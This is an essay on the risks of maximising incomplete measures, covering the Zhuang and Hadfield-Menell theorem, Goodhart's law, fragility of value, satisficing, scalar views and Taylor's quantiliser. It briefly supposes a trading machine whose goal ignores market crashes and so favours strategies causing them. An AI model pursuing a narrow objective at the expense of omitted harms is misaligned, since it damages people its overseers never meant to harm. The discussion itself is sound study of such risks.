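If the true value is *x* + *y*, the planner loses nothing by ignoring knowledge, because each unit of pleasure replaces the unit of knowledge she gives up. If it is √*x* + √*y*, each good has some value without the other, but each extra unit adds less than the last. If she then spends everything on pleasure, she gets 29 per cent less value than she could have.

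Goods that can fully replace each other may still be worth different amounts. Suppose a unit of knowledge is worth two units of pleasure, so the true value of *x* units of pleasure and *y* units of knowledge is *x* + 2*y*. Moving from 50 units of each to 100 units of pleasure alone then reduces the value from 150 to 100, although enough extra pleasure would make up for any loss of knowledge. Ignoring a good is harmless only if what replaces it is worth at least as much for the same resources. Hedonists think this is always true of knowledge, because they believe it has value only as a means to pleasure.

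### A measure that works at first

The planner may not start from the best division, or with all her resources in use. Suppose she has produced only 30 units each of pleasure and knowledge, for a true value of 30, and has 40 units of resources left. She can raise pleasure from 30 to 70 without giving up any knowledge, and the true value rises with it, to 45.8. After that, she can get more pleasure only by cutting knowledge. At 90 units of pleasure and 10 of knowledge, the true value is back to 30, and at 100 and 0 it is zero.

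For the first forty units, every increase in the measure was a real improvement. Anyone who checked the measure against the true value over that range would have found that it ranked every outcome correctly, and might have concluded that it was safe to keep increasing it.

The planner also used her spare resources first, but if pleasure is her only target, she has no reason to. An outcome with 70 units of pleasure and 30 of knowledge gets the same score as one with 70 units of pleasure and no knowledge, so she would start by taking resources from knowledge if that were slightly quicker than finding the spare ones.

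### The general result

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that this kind of loss is very general. The paper considers a person who gives a machine an incomplete list of goals, much as King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then starved. But the mathematics applies to any process that maximises a fixed measure.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the world contains several goods, and the true value rises when there is more of any of them. Increasing any good uses up limited resources, and each good has a floor below which it can't fall. The measure covers only some of the goods. They first show that if the process of maximising the measure settles on a final outcome, every good that the measure omits must be at its floor. If one were still above its floor, we could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase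 a good that the measure includes. This would raise the measure, so the process wouldn't have finished.

This first result doesn't imply that the outcome is bad. If the true value is *x* + *y*, for example, the outcome with no knowledge at all is as good as any other. To guarantee a loss, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need a further condition. For any standard of value, however low, the possible outcomes that meet it must not stretch off to infinity in any direction. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any one way must make the result either impossible or worse than the standard.

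Given that condition, one of the outcomes that meet the standard scores highest on the measure. If an omitted good in that outcome is above its floor, we can take a little from it and add a little to a measured good, which raises the score further. The new outcome must fail the standard, because it scores higher than any outcome that meets it. A process that keeps raising the measure will therefore eventually score higher than every outcome that meets the standard. This holds for any standard we pick, so the true value can fall as low as you like, provided the floor of some omitted good is low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that without the condition this result is not guaranteed for every incomplete measure.

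The sum *x* + *y* fails the condition, because a million units of pleasure and minus 999,900 of knowledge would still add up to 100. The formula √(*xy*) makes sense only when neither good is negative, so the planner can lose everything but no more. An unlimited loss requires a good that can fall far below zero, as comfort does when it turns into pain. It is hard to see how knowledge or friendship could, since nobody can have fewer than zero friends. For goods like these, the theorem supports the fear that we will lose all of them, but not that things will get worse without limit.

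Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a website that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100, so each further unit of a good uses up more of that limit than the one before. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity take more effort and money, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement in their measure.

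The best outcome has 5 of each good, for a value of 20. If the designers push the two measured goods up to 6 each, the other two fall to about 3.7 each and the value falls to 19.5. With the measured goods at 7 each, the others fall to 1 each and the value to 16. The score is highest when the measured goods are just over 7.07 each, which leaves none of the others and a value of 14.1. Going from 7 to this maximum adds only 0.14 to the measured goods in total and takes 2 from the others.

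In this example, the true value is a simple sum and the loss comes entirely from rising costs, so the loss doesn't require goods that are worthless without each other. But the maximum loss here is 29 per cent, far smaller than the unlimited loss in the theorem.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem describes where the process ends up, though not how soon the value starts to fall or how far the process will get. It also assumes that the goods compete for resources, but in real life they often support one another. Someone who wants only pleasure may still spend a good deal on learning, because people enjoy it.

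Suppose the planner spends *k* of her 100 units on knowledge. She gets one unit of pleasure from each unit she spends on pleasure directly, and another 12√*k* because people enjoy learning. Total pleasure is greatest when *k* is 36, so even if she cares only about pleasure, she will spend more than a third of her resources on knowledge. The best *k* for pleasure falls to 9 if direct spending yields twice as much pleasure per unit, and to about 0.4 if it yields ten times as much.

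Maximising a narrow measure can protect something the measure omits, as long as that thing is a good means to what the measure includes. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that the main theories of well-being have fairly similar practical implications today, because money, health and education help people on all of them. The implications would be very different for a civilisation that could design minds to order. This is a reason to worry more about maximising total pleasure in the distant future than in next year's health budget.

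The theorem also assumes that nobody changes the measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two ways to avoid its result. The first is to increase the measured goods only in ways that leave the others unchanged. The planner who started with 30 of each good would then stop at 70 and 30, which is an improvement, but she would need a way to protect goods that she can't measure and may not have thought of. The second is to update the measure regularly. At 70 and 30, another unit of knowledge is worth more than twice as much as another unit of pleasure, so she should make knowledge her target for a while.

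If the process never wastes resources and the planner always targets the goods that currently matter most, small steps are guaranteed to make things better. If she also protects the remaining goods at each step, and trades the goods that matter most against those that matter least, she will eventually reach the best outcome. If the process may waste resources, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off at once. Either way, she has to know which good currently matters most, but she chose a narrow measure because she couldn't put a number on one of the goods.

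*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) counts the theorem among several arguments for limiting how hard a system optimises. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave some questions to later work, including what happens when people are unsure what they value and how to combine many people's preferences. The theorem is about one person's values, so it is not an objection to adding up people's welfare. It becomes relevant when somebody uses that sum as a target and the sum leaves out equality, variety or some part of what makes a life good.

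### Goodhart's law

Even a measure with no deliberate omissions may track its goal imperfectly. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. People now call this Goodhart's law and usually state it more broadly: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four ways this can happen, following a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant. The simplest is noise. If you choose basketball players by height alone, you will get better players than by choosing at random, but the tallest person available probably won't be the best player.

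Suppose people's true ability averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10, and a test adds a random error with the same standard deviation. If both follow a bell curve, a person who scores 90 has an expected ability of only 70, because on average half of the 40 points above the mean come from luck. But someone who scores 80 has an expected ability of 65, so the higher scorer is still the better choice. Choosing by a measure with this kind of noise gives disappointing results, but not worse ones than ignoring the measure would. The noise is also easy to correct for, since we can work out in advance how far the results are likely to fall short.

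A measure that fails at extremes is more dangerous. It tracks the goal well in ordinary circumstances, but pushing it takes us to circumstances where it no longer does. The planner who started with 30 of each good had such a measure. As pleasure rose from 30 to 70, value always rose with it, without any noise, but beyond 70 every further increase in pleasure reduced value. She could not have predicted this from any amount of data from the first stage, unless she also knew that her resources were about to run out.

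A measure can fail in two other ways. It may usually accompany a goal without helping to cause it, so that changing the measure has no effect on the goal, and people who know what we are measuring may try to manipulate it. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises the same classification and then discusses real cases in which measures have gone wrong. A government that judged its policies by how happy people say they are could run into all four problems. People's answers depend partly on their mood that day, and if the government pushed hard enough, it might find it easier to change the answers than to improve people's lives.

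El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version of the law, on which pushing a measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong version, on which it is harmful. They prove that which version holds depends on how likely extreme errors in the measure are (the tail of the error distribution).

For example, suppose a test of the same ability is perfectly accurate except that, in one case in a thousand, a fault adds a huge and unpredictable number of points. If we choose the highest scorer out of ten people, we will almost certainly avoid the fault, and the person's expected ability is about 65. Choosing from a hundred people raises this to about 73, but with a thousand it falls to about 62, because there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one score is faulty, and a faulty score always comes top. With ten thousand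 it is about 50, which is no better than choosing at random. If faults were more common among people of low ability, choosing the highest scorer out of ten thousand would be worse than choosing at random.

### A missing good and a slight error

The danger of maximising a narrow measure depends partly on how much it leaves out. Yudkowsky's examples of fragile value each omit something entirely, such as boredom or consciousness. Grace (2022) replies in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that these examples show very little about smaller mistakes. She says we could just as well call human faces fragile, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, but a machine that has learned from many photographs hardly ever does. In her view, leaving out boredom is the kind of mistake people make when they write down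 their values from memory, and systems that learn from examples may not make it.

The planner's budget supports Grace's point. Suppose the planner includes both goods but gets their weights wrong, maximising *x*ᵃ*y*¹⁻ᵃ instead of √(*xy*), for which *a* is a half. She then spends a fraction *a* of her budget on pleasure. If she sets *a* at 0.6, she ends up with 60 units of pleasure and 40 of knowledge, and loses only 2 per cent of the best possible value. At 0.8 she loses 20 per cent. Even at 0.99, with almost no weight on knowledge, she keeps about a fifth of the value, and she loses all of it only if she gives knowledge no weight.

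Grace adds that she can't think of any slight difference between two sets of values that would be a disaster. But suppose the planner's measure is 0.51*x* + 0.49*y*. At an even split it gives 50, which is correct. At 60 and 40 it gives 50.2, when the true value is 49.0. Over this range the error is little more than 2 per cent. But a unit of pleasure always scores slightly higher than a unit of knowledge, so if the planner maximises this measure she will spend everything on pleasure, and the true value will be zero. The planner wrongly assumed that the goods could replace each other, which made almost no difference while she had plenty of both.

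Grace could fairly answer that this measure is more than slightly wrong, since it gives a worthless outcome a score of 51. She could add that a system would learn from enough examples that people don't want lives of pleasure and ignorance, though this depends on some of the examples being about such lives. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a slight error. Grace is right that we lose little by maximising a measure that is nearly correct everywhere. But as her critics point out, people can usually check a measure only in familiar circumstances, and maximising it may lead to unfamiliar ones.

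Grace's other argument starts from the fact that people's values differ, probably even after a great deal of reflection. One person might also reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. If you could accept a future shaped by somebody else's values, then some distance from your own values is tolerable. But Grace admits that you might still lose a great deal compared with the future you would have chosen.

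In *But exactly how complex and fragile*, Grace points out that a measure rarely operates alone. Many people and organisations already have narrow aims, but laws, social pressure and individual campaigners push back when they go too far. If this correction is faster than the damage, the planner might get to 70 and 30 before people complain about their ignorance and she changes course. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is compatible with this, because it applies only when the measure stays fixed. Whether correction would be fast enough is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a town council and something much more powerful.

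### How much one flaw could cost

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that a single mistake could lose most of the value of the future, even if nobody suffers and everyone gets what they want. They call a future mostly great if it has at least half the value of the best one we could feasibly achieve. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who are free to live as they like, with peace, a restored natural world and very little animal suffering. Many people would assume that this future is mostly great.

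But its inhabitants might be making a serious moral mistake without noticing. They might mistreat digital minds, misunderstand what makes a life go well, live nearly identical lives when variety matters, or keep the population small when a larger one would be much better. Everyone could still be content despite any of these mistakes. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that terrible practices, such as slavery and the subjugation of women, were normal for most of recorded history and often did not seem wrong at the time. They also observe that people with very different moral views, from environmentalists to religious conservatives, each think the present world is making some enormous mistake.

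To show how one flaw could matter so much, they suggest that the value of the future might be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. In their model, each factor is independent and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future has a value of about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile, which stands for the best feasible future, scores 0.48. So three-quarters of futures have less than about 7 per cent of the value of the best, and only about 1.5 per cent have more than half.

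Most of this result comes from multiplying the factors. If we average the same five factors instead, the best feasible future scores about 0.87 and a typical one scores 0.5, so about 69 per cent of futures are mostly great. The assumption that factors can fall to zero also matters. If we multiply them but each one lies between 0.5 and 1, the average future has about a third of the value of the best. The assumption that the factors are independent matters less. If all five were always equal, and could again range from 0 to 1, only 13 per cent of futures would be mostly great.

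So the model, like the planner's budget, depends on how far one good can make up for the lack of another. Moorhouse and MacAskill support multiplication with the example of people whose lives are going very well except for chronic pain or severe depression. They suggest that such people may be much closer to average well-being than to the best lives. This is plausible, but pain and depression may do so much harm because they are bad in themselves and spoil other things. Someone who enjoys everything else in life but never learns any history doesn't seem to lose nearly as much. Multiplication fits some goods much better than others, and there is little reason to think it fits all of them.

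On Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition, a future has less than 60 per cent of the value of the best feasible one only if we should give it up for a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the best and a 40 per cent chance of extinction. Many people would surely refuse that gamble if they could have the common-sense utopia for certain. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion is not intuitively obvious, but reply that it is hard to find a plausible theory that supports the refusal.

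The most obvious undemanding theory puts an upper limit on how much value a civilisation can produce, so that the common-sense utopia is already close to the limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill think most theories of this kind are demanding in other ways. If good things and bad things have separate limits, a civilisation spread over billions of galaxies might reach the limit for good things and still lose more than half its value because a minute fraction of its resources went to something bad. That fraction could amount to a solar system of misery.

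If we subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, small flaws matter less. But suppose a million galaxies of good things exactly balance a million galaxies of bad ones, so the whole is worth nothing. Adding one happy solar system would then make the whole mostly great. This result is strange, though perhaps no stranger than preferring a 40 per cent risk of extinction to a hundred billion wonderful lives.

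Grace's position is closer to Moorhouse and MacAskill's than it looks. Grace thinks we might get a future that we would recognise as a wondrous utopia, though not the best one. Moorhouse and MacAskill could agree, and add that this utopia might have a thousandth of the value of the best. A reply in the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against assuming that a future with a tiny fraction of the best feasible value must be barren. Even our own world, without any of its harm and pain, might have only a tiny fraction of that value. Yudkowsky makes the much stronger claim that a future without some part of our values would contain almost nothing of worth, which *No Easy Eutopia* doesn't establish.

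The total view makes a near-best future very hard to reach, and missing goods have little to do with it. If value grows in proportion to the number of good lives, a civilisation has to use nearly all the resources it can reach, in nearly the best way. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that we could affect 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of what was possible, even if every life in it were excellent and contained all the love, knowledge and variety anyone could want.

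Their argument therefore gives only limited support to anyone wary of maximising. If the lack of one good can remove most of the future's value, maximising a narrow measure is dangerous. But Moorhouse and MacAskill also think that a society would probably reach a near-best future only by deliberately aiming for one. The planner who stays at 30 units of pleasure and 30 of knowledge will never end up with nothing, but she gives up 20 of the 50 points of value she could have had.

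## Improving instead of maximising

The 2012 commenter said he tried to improve utility instead of maximising it. Taken literally, this restricts him very little, because someone who keeps improving a thing may end up maximising it. But it could also stand for a more definite rule, such as accepting only changes that make nothing worse, stopping at what is good enough, denying that anyone has a duty to do the best, or limiting how hard we push a measure we don't fully trust.

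Suppose a town council can adopt one of four plans, and scores each for health and learning.

| Plan | Health | Learning | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Use an empty room at the clinic | 45 | 40 | 85 |
| Close the library on Mondays to pay for a nurse | 60 | 39 | 99 |
| Close the library altogether to pay for a hospital ward | 80 | 30 | 110 |

A council builds the ward if it maximises the sum. If it accepts only changes that make nothing worse, it can use the empty room but can't hire the nurse. If any sum above 90 is good enough, it may hire the nurse or build the ward. If it thinks plans are only better or worse than one another, it ranks the ward highest but has no duty to build it. And if it doubts its own figures, it might pick at random from the better of the plans that councils ordinarily adopt, few of which would involve closing a library.

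### Changes that make nothing worse

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Strong Pareto, which Hedden and Muñoz defend, applies the same idea to different goods. A cautious improver acts on this principle by making only changes that are better in some respect and worse in none.

This is attractive because she needs no exchange rate between goods. The council can use the empty room without deciding how much health is worth a given amount of learning. It also can't lose anything on its list, though it may lose something nobody thought to list.

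However, the rule blocks most real choices. Hiring the nurse would raise health by 20 points but lower learning by one, so the council would have to refuse. Taxes, roads and vaccinations all harm somebody in some way. The more goods we count, the harder it is to find a change that harms none of them. If a change is equally likely to help or harm each of ten independent goods, the chance that it harms none is 1 in 1,024.

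The rule also protects whatever situation we start from. Suppose an earlier council has already closed the library and built the ward. The rule now forbids giving up a few beds to reopen the library, because health would fall. Anyone who fears the damage a reckless maximiser might do should worry about a rule that would prevent them from undoing it.

People who follow the rule must also decide what counts as a respect. Ruth Chang imagines adding a murder-mystery epilogue to *Pride and Prejudice*, which would give the book more of one kind of literary merit but make it a worse novel. Hedden and Muñoz answer as they did about unbalanced lives, by counting unity as a further respect. This defends their principle reasonably well but makes it less useful as a rule for action, since each new respect is another way for a change to fail. If the council counts the balance between health and learning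 as a good, even using the empty room involves a loss, because it creates a gap of five points where there was none.

### Good enough

To satisfice is to choose an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Often this is just a sensible way to maximise. Someone might buy the first decent kettle she sees because a better one isn't worth a week of searching. In 1984 the philosopher Michael Slote went further, arguing that it can be reasonable to take the worse of two options even if the better one would take no more time, effort or money.

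Later defenders have mostly wanted to limit how much morality can require of us. *Satisficing* uses charity as an example. Common sense permits us to give either five or fifty per cent to relief work, though fifty is obviously better. If the better act is not a duty, common sense seems to require only what is good enough.

The simplest version of the rule sets a threshold and permits any act whose outcome is above it. Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, objects that every version he formulates permits people to bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one. Suppose a boat is about to rescue six people, and rescuing five would be good enough. Owen holds one of them back for no reason. Five people survive, so the rule permits what he does. Permitting this is much harder to accept than permitting someone to give no more than five per cent, because Owen could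 save the sixth person just by leaving the boat alone.

Bradley concludes that appeals to personal sacrifice fail too. A satisficer might say that we may do less than the best only when the best would require a personal sacrifice, so Owen has no excuse, since he gains nothing by holding the sixth person back. But if he had bet somebody five pounds that only five people would be rescued, letting the sixth go would cost him five pounds, and he would have an excuse. We could insist that the sacrifice be large, but then we need to explain why Owen may hold the sixth person back for a large enough bet.

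Richard Yetter Chappell proposes a version of satisficing based on effort. As Slater explains in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*, it limits how much willpower a situation can require, and people must do at least as much good as they could with the effort they are making. This handles Owen's case, because he could have done more good with no more effort. Slater still thinks that satisficing fails.

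One difficulty for the effort rule is a case in which Mia is permitted to stay outside a burning building because going in would take more willpower than morality can require of her. If she goes in, she can save one child or, with no more effort, two. The rule permits her to save neither child but forbids her to save only one. Some philosophers will accept this, since leaving the second child behind does seem wrong once she is inside, but it is odd that she can avoid wrongdoing by letting both children die.

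Satisficing has a more basic fault for somebody worried about narrow measures. Suppose the council measures only health, and a score of 60 is good enough. The nurse and the ward both pass, so the rule permits the council to build the ward and close the library. It also permits the council to stop at the nurse, but gives it no reason to. The effort version is worse in this respect, because it requires the council to build the ward if the ward takes no more effort than the nurse and scores higher on the council's measure.

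### Better and worse without a duty

Alastair Norcross thinks utilitarians should give up the threshold between right and wrong acts. Suppose morality required us to give ten per cent of our income, so that giving nine per cent would be wrong. If each pound does the same amount of good, the step from nine to ten is worth no more than the step from eight to nine or from ten to eleven. Norcross argues that a utilitarian has no good reason to draw the line at any point, even at the best act. His theory, scalar utilitarianism, ranks acts by how much better one is than another, without making any of them a duty.

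Norcross suggests that scalar consequentialists can still use the words "right" and "wrong" relative to a standard that the conversation supplies, much as we call someone tall for a jockey. According to *Is Norcross Right about Right* (2025), the scalar view is presumably also compatible with eliminating rightness, so a scalar consequentialist might drop the words altogether.

Case argues in *Rethinking Demandingness* that scalar and satisficing consequentialism are no less demanding than the maximising kind, although many readers expect a theory without duties to be easier to live with. The argument has some force. If a scalar utilitarian spends her savings on a holiday, nobody can tell her that she has broken a duty. But she has to agree that giving the money away would have been much better, and that she had more reason to do it, so she is under nearly as much pressure to give as a maximiser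 would be.

One defender of consequentialism has suggested that maximising, satisficing and scalar views don't really conflict. We can consistently say that Mia has most reason to save both children, that we shouldn't blame her for staying outside, and that saving one is better than saving none. This seems right, and it helps explain why none of the three views addresses the commenter's fear. He was afraid of being wrong about what the good is, whereas these views concern how much a person must do for it. A scalar utilitarian who measures only health will still rank the ward above the nurse, and she has a reason to move up the ranking whether or not she has a duty to.

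### When no option is best

So far the council has been able to say which plan is better. If it can't compare health with learning, it may find that no plan is at least as good as all the others. It still has to choose, even if it chooses to change nothing.

Amartya Sen dealt with this by distinguishing optimal from maximal options. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every alternative, and maximal if no alternative is better. *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen, 1997) gives as one reason for paying attention to the act of choosing that we may have to choose before we have finished judging. We can then still maximise in his sense even when we cannot optimise.

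Gray's lecture slides, *Optimization and Maximization*, illustrate this with three options: saving a life, winning a sum of money and winning a slightly larger sum. Gray supposes that someone can't compare saving the life with either prize. The larger prize is better than the smaller one, which rules the smaller one out. Saving the life and winning the larger prize are both maximal, because no option is better than either of them. Neither is optimal, because neither is at least as good as the other. Someone who insisted on an optimal option would therefore have nothing to choose.

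This weakens the contrast between improving and maximising. Somebody who moves only to better options will stop when nothing available is better than what she has. Her option is then maximal, so she has maximised in Sen's sense. If the commenter doubts maximising because he thinks we can't fully compare love with knowledge, he could give up those doubts without changing his mind about the comparison.

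Choosing options merely because nothing beats them can leave someone worse off after a series of choices. Suppose Gray's chooser has the larger prize, and somebody offers to exchange it for the chance to save the life. She accepts because saving the life is no worse, then exchanges that chance for the smaller prize because it is no worse either. Neither exchange gave her something worse than what she had, but she ends up with less money and nothing else. To avoid this, she has to remember what she gave up earlier or switch only when the new option is better. The second policy is safer, but it would keep her wherever she started.

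### Pushing less hard on a doubtful measure

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave a warning about effective altruism that was closer to the commenter's. The movement uses evidence to look for ways of doing as much good as possible. Karnofsky thought that maximising was central to its ideas, and dangerous for people who can't be sure what they should maximise. He thought its members avoided most of the danger because they were more moderate in practice than in theory.

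One reply argued that they had not been moderate enough, because too many people were crowding into the few careers that seemed best and dismissing useful work elsewhere. It added that moderate effort towards a roughly stated goal usually helps a great deal, but further effort helps less and less and can eventually do harm.

A reader objected that the best opportunities are so much better than the rest that settling for good ones is a serious loss. Two projects better than 90 per cent of the alternatives might do less good together than a single project better than 99 per cent. That is a reason to search harder, though not without limit. The reply described spending 1 per cent of the movement's giving on the search as obviously right, 10 per cent as defensible and half as unreasonable.

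Another reader pointed out that "maximising" can mean pushing one measure as far as it will go, or it can mean that we are never finished, so that after saving a hundred lives it is just as important to save one more. Someone who believes we are never finished can still keep checking whether her measure is any good.

Karnofsky's warning leaves open how moderate to be. Jessica Taylor proposed a way to decide this, which works under certain assumptions. She developed it for artificial intelligence at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but it applies to any decision-maker. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea with the example of a machine whose task is to win money on the stock market. If the machine's goal doesn't account for the harm of crashes, a strategy that causes one may score very well.

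Taylor's alternative, the quantiliser, starts with ordinary options, such as things people might do, weighted by how likely people are to do them. It ranks these options by the measure, keeps the top fraction *q* and picks one of those at random. If *q* is 0.1, it picks from the top tenth.

This limits hidden harm. Suppose ordinary options have an average hidden harm of *c*, and no option has a hidden harm below zero. If the top tenth averaged more than 10*c*, they alone would bring the overall average above *c*, which is impossible. In general, the expected hidden harm of a quantiliser's choice is at most *c*/*q*, which is ten times the ordinary average when *q* is 0.1 and a hundred times when *q* is 0.01.

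For example, suppose a health ministry has a thousand equally likely ordinary plans, which score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 1,000. But the highest-scoring plan would also do 20,000 points of damage that the ministry doesn't measure.

| Way of choosing | Average score | Average hidden cost | Score minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any plan at random | 500.5 | 20 | 480.5 |
| At random from the top tenth | 950.5 | 200 | 750.5 |
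| At random from the top hundredth | 995.5 | 2,000 | −1,004.5 |
| The highest-scoring plan | 1,000 | 20,000 | −19,000 |

The ministry gets most of the benefit by choosing at random from the top tenth of plans. Narrowing the choice to the top hundredth adds 45 points and multiplies the cost by ten. Caution would give up far more benefit if one plan were enormously better than the rest, which the reader who defended maximising thought was often true of charities. Suppose one plan in a thousand saved 10,000 lives and each of the others saved ten. A random choice from the top tenth would then save about 110 lives on average, rather than 10,000.

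Someone without a list of every ordinary plan can get similar protection by drawing ten at random and choosing the best. A disastrous plan can be chosen only if it is among the ten, so it is at most ten times as likely to be chosen as it would be if a single plan were drawn at random.

MIRI describes quantilisation as a way to make satisficing precise. An ordinary satisficer may hand its job to a ruthless maximiser, because that can be a very effective way to get a good enough result. A quantiliser will seldom do this if people ordinarily don't. But this protection depends entirely on what people ordinarily do. In a society that practised slavery, many ordinary options involved it, and some would have scored well on a measure of wealth.

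The guarantee also weakens over a series of choices. Suppose a disaster happens only when three plans in a row come from the top tenth. If the plans are independent, ordinary conduct leads to disaster one time in a thousand. A quantiliser with *q* at 0.1 picks from the top tenth every time, so it always causes the disaster. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games and where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

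### One improvement after another

A council that dislikes sudden change might cut its library's opening hours one at a time. If it measures only health, and the savings from each cut pay for a little more care, every cut is an improvement by its own standard. It will stop when the library has no hours left, which is the result a maximising council would have chosen at the start. The planner with a fixed budget for pleasure and knowledge would likewise reach pure pleasure, one unit at a time.

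Repeated improvement doesn't always lead to the maximum. Someone whose gains are 5, then 2.5, then 1.25, and so on, can continue for ever without gaining 10 in total. She may also get stuck: if four plans in a row are worth 10, 12, 11 and 20, and she can move only to a neighbouring plan that is better, she will stop at 12. Things the measure leaves out are still unprotected in both cases, since she falls short of the maximum because of the options available to her, not because she has noticed that anything is missing.

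Small steps can even hide a mistake. The philosopher Cristian Constantinescu asks whether adding two mildly insightful lines to a David Lodge novel would make it better, and suspects that some improvements are too slight to count. Hedden and Muñoz reply that a tiny improvement is still an improvement. That seems right, but it means that tiny losses count too, and they can add up. Suppose each hour of library closure adds one point of health and removes 1.1 points of learning. Nobody will notice a net loss of a tenth of a point, but after a hundred hours the town is ten points worse off.

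Going slowly helps only if people use the time to check the measure. A council that asks residents what they miss after every ten hours of closure may discover, while it still has most of its library, that learning matters. It could also ask before making a single large change, but the answers would probably be worse because people would have to imagine the loss.

The mere addition argument, which repeatedly adds people and then evens out everyone's welfare, is also a chain of apparent improvements. A person who accepts each one will reach a vast population of lives barely worth living without ever trying to maximise anything.

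Someone who allows no losses can stop the chain early. She can accept the newcomers if she counts only how well particular people are doing. But she must refuse to even out welfare, since this takes some from the people who were there first. She avoids the Repugnant Conclusion by leaving the newcomers permanently much worse off than everyone else, which few people would regard as a solution.

A satisficer who values total welfare may stop at any population with a high enough total. She may also choose the vast population of the Repugnant Conclusion, and she has to admit that it is better. Scalar utilitarians admit this too, and deny only that we have a duty to produce it. A quantiliser would rarely create such a population, because people ordinarily don't. But the Repugnant Conclusion is about which population is better, and a rule for choosing between populations doesn't answer that question.

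### Double or nothing

The philosopher Thomas Hurka devised a gamble that is uncomfortable for anyone who maximises expected total welfare. Pressing a button has a 51 per cent chance of creating a new world and doubling total welfare, and a 49 per cent chance of destroying everything. If the present total is 1, pressing the button has an expected total of 0.51 × 2, or 1.02, so a maximiser should press it. If the gamble succeeds, she faces the same choice with twice as much at stake, and should press again.

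After ten presses, there is only about a 1 in 840 chance that anything will be left, but if it is, the total will be 1,024 times what it was. The expected total will therefore be 22 per cent higher than at the start. However many presses she plans, one more would raise the expected total further, but if she never stops, she is certain to destroy everything.

Someone who allows no losses will refuse the first press if she considers each possible result separately, because she would lose everything in one of them. But by the same reasoning she could never drive a patient to hospital, since the ambulance might crash. She could compare people's overall prospects instead. In Hurka's version, the people who already exist gain nothing and face a 49 per cent chance of death, so she would still refuse. If the button doubled their own welfare rather than creating a new world, each person's expected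 welfare would rise by 2 per cent, and she would no longer object.

A satisficer may well find the present world good enough, so she is permitted to leave the button alone. But pressing it is also permissible, because it has a higher expected total. To rule out pressing, she has to change her test, for example by requiring a 99 per cent chance that the world remains good enough. Scalar utilitarianism helps her even less, because it implies that refusing to press is slightly worse than pressing, though it breaks no duty.

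If she can't compare the survival of this world with the creation of another, neither option is better than the other, so Sen's rule allows both. A quantiliser would almost always refuse, because very few people would press such a button. If pressing it makes up a millionth of ordinary options and *q* is 0.1, a quantiliser presses it at most once in every 100,000 offers. This is reassuring, but it is strange that the refusal depends on how few people would press the button. If a tenth of ordinary people would press it and pressing it scored highest, the quantiliser would always press it.

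We can also refuse the gamble by changing how much we value a larger total. Suppose the value of a total *T* is √*T*. Doubling the total then multiplies its value by only 1.41, and 51 per cent of that is 0.72, which is less than the 1 we already have. But someone with these values would accept the same odds of quadrupling the total, since that would double its value and 0.51 × 2 is again 1.02. Value needs an upper limit if she is to refuse every gamble at these odds once the total is large enough. If the value were *T*/(*T* + 1), for example, she would press Hurka's button only while the total was below about 0.02.

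Hurka's own view that extra people matter less when there are already many is a change of this kind. On *A* × √*n*, doubling the number of people at the same average welfare multiplies value by 1.41, so the gamble is bad. But giving less weight to extra people helps only when the prize is more people. If the button doubled everyone's welfare instead, *A* × √*n* would double too, and the gamble would look good again.

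Every way of refusing such gambles has a drawback. Suppose each press had a 99.9 per cent chance of multiplying welfare by ten. Refusing a single press seems timid, yet after 10,000 presses the chance that anything remained would be less than 1 in 20,000. Anyone who wants to stop at some point has to turn down a deal that looks as good as the one before it, or deny that a series of deals, each better than the last, always leads to something better.

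### A wider measure or a more cautious choice

The commenter favoured improving over maximising because value is complex, but complexity doesn't by itself rule out maximising. Alan Carter's theory includes several goods and still picks out a best available outcome. If the council knows that learning matters, it should count learning too and decide how much health to give up for it. Settling for a lower health score would still leave learning uncounted.

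The economist Tyler Cowen argued in 1996 that a measure that counts total welfare as one good among several faces much the same dilemma as variable-value views. Suppose the measure can rank every pair of outcomes, and one outcome is far better than another in every respect except total welfare. Now keep adding welfare to the worse outcome. Unless further welfare eventually counts for almost nothing, it will outweigh all the other goods, and the measure will behave much like total utility once the numbers are large.

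A pluralist can deny that every pair of outcomes can be ranked. She might say that, at some point, the extra welfare and the other goods are not comparable. She can then only look for an option that no other option beats, and two reasonable people may choose differently. This is a real drawback for anyone who wanted a theory to settle such choices, but it may describe those choices accurately.

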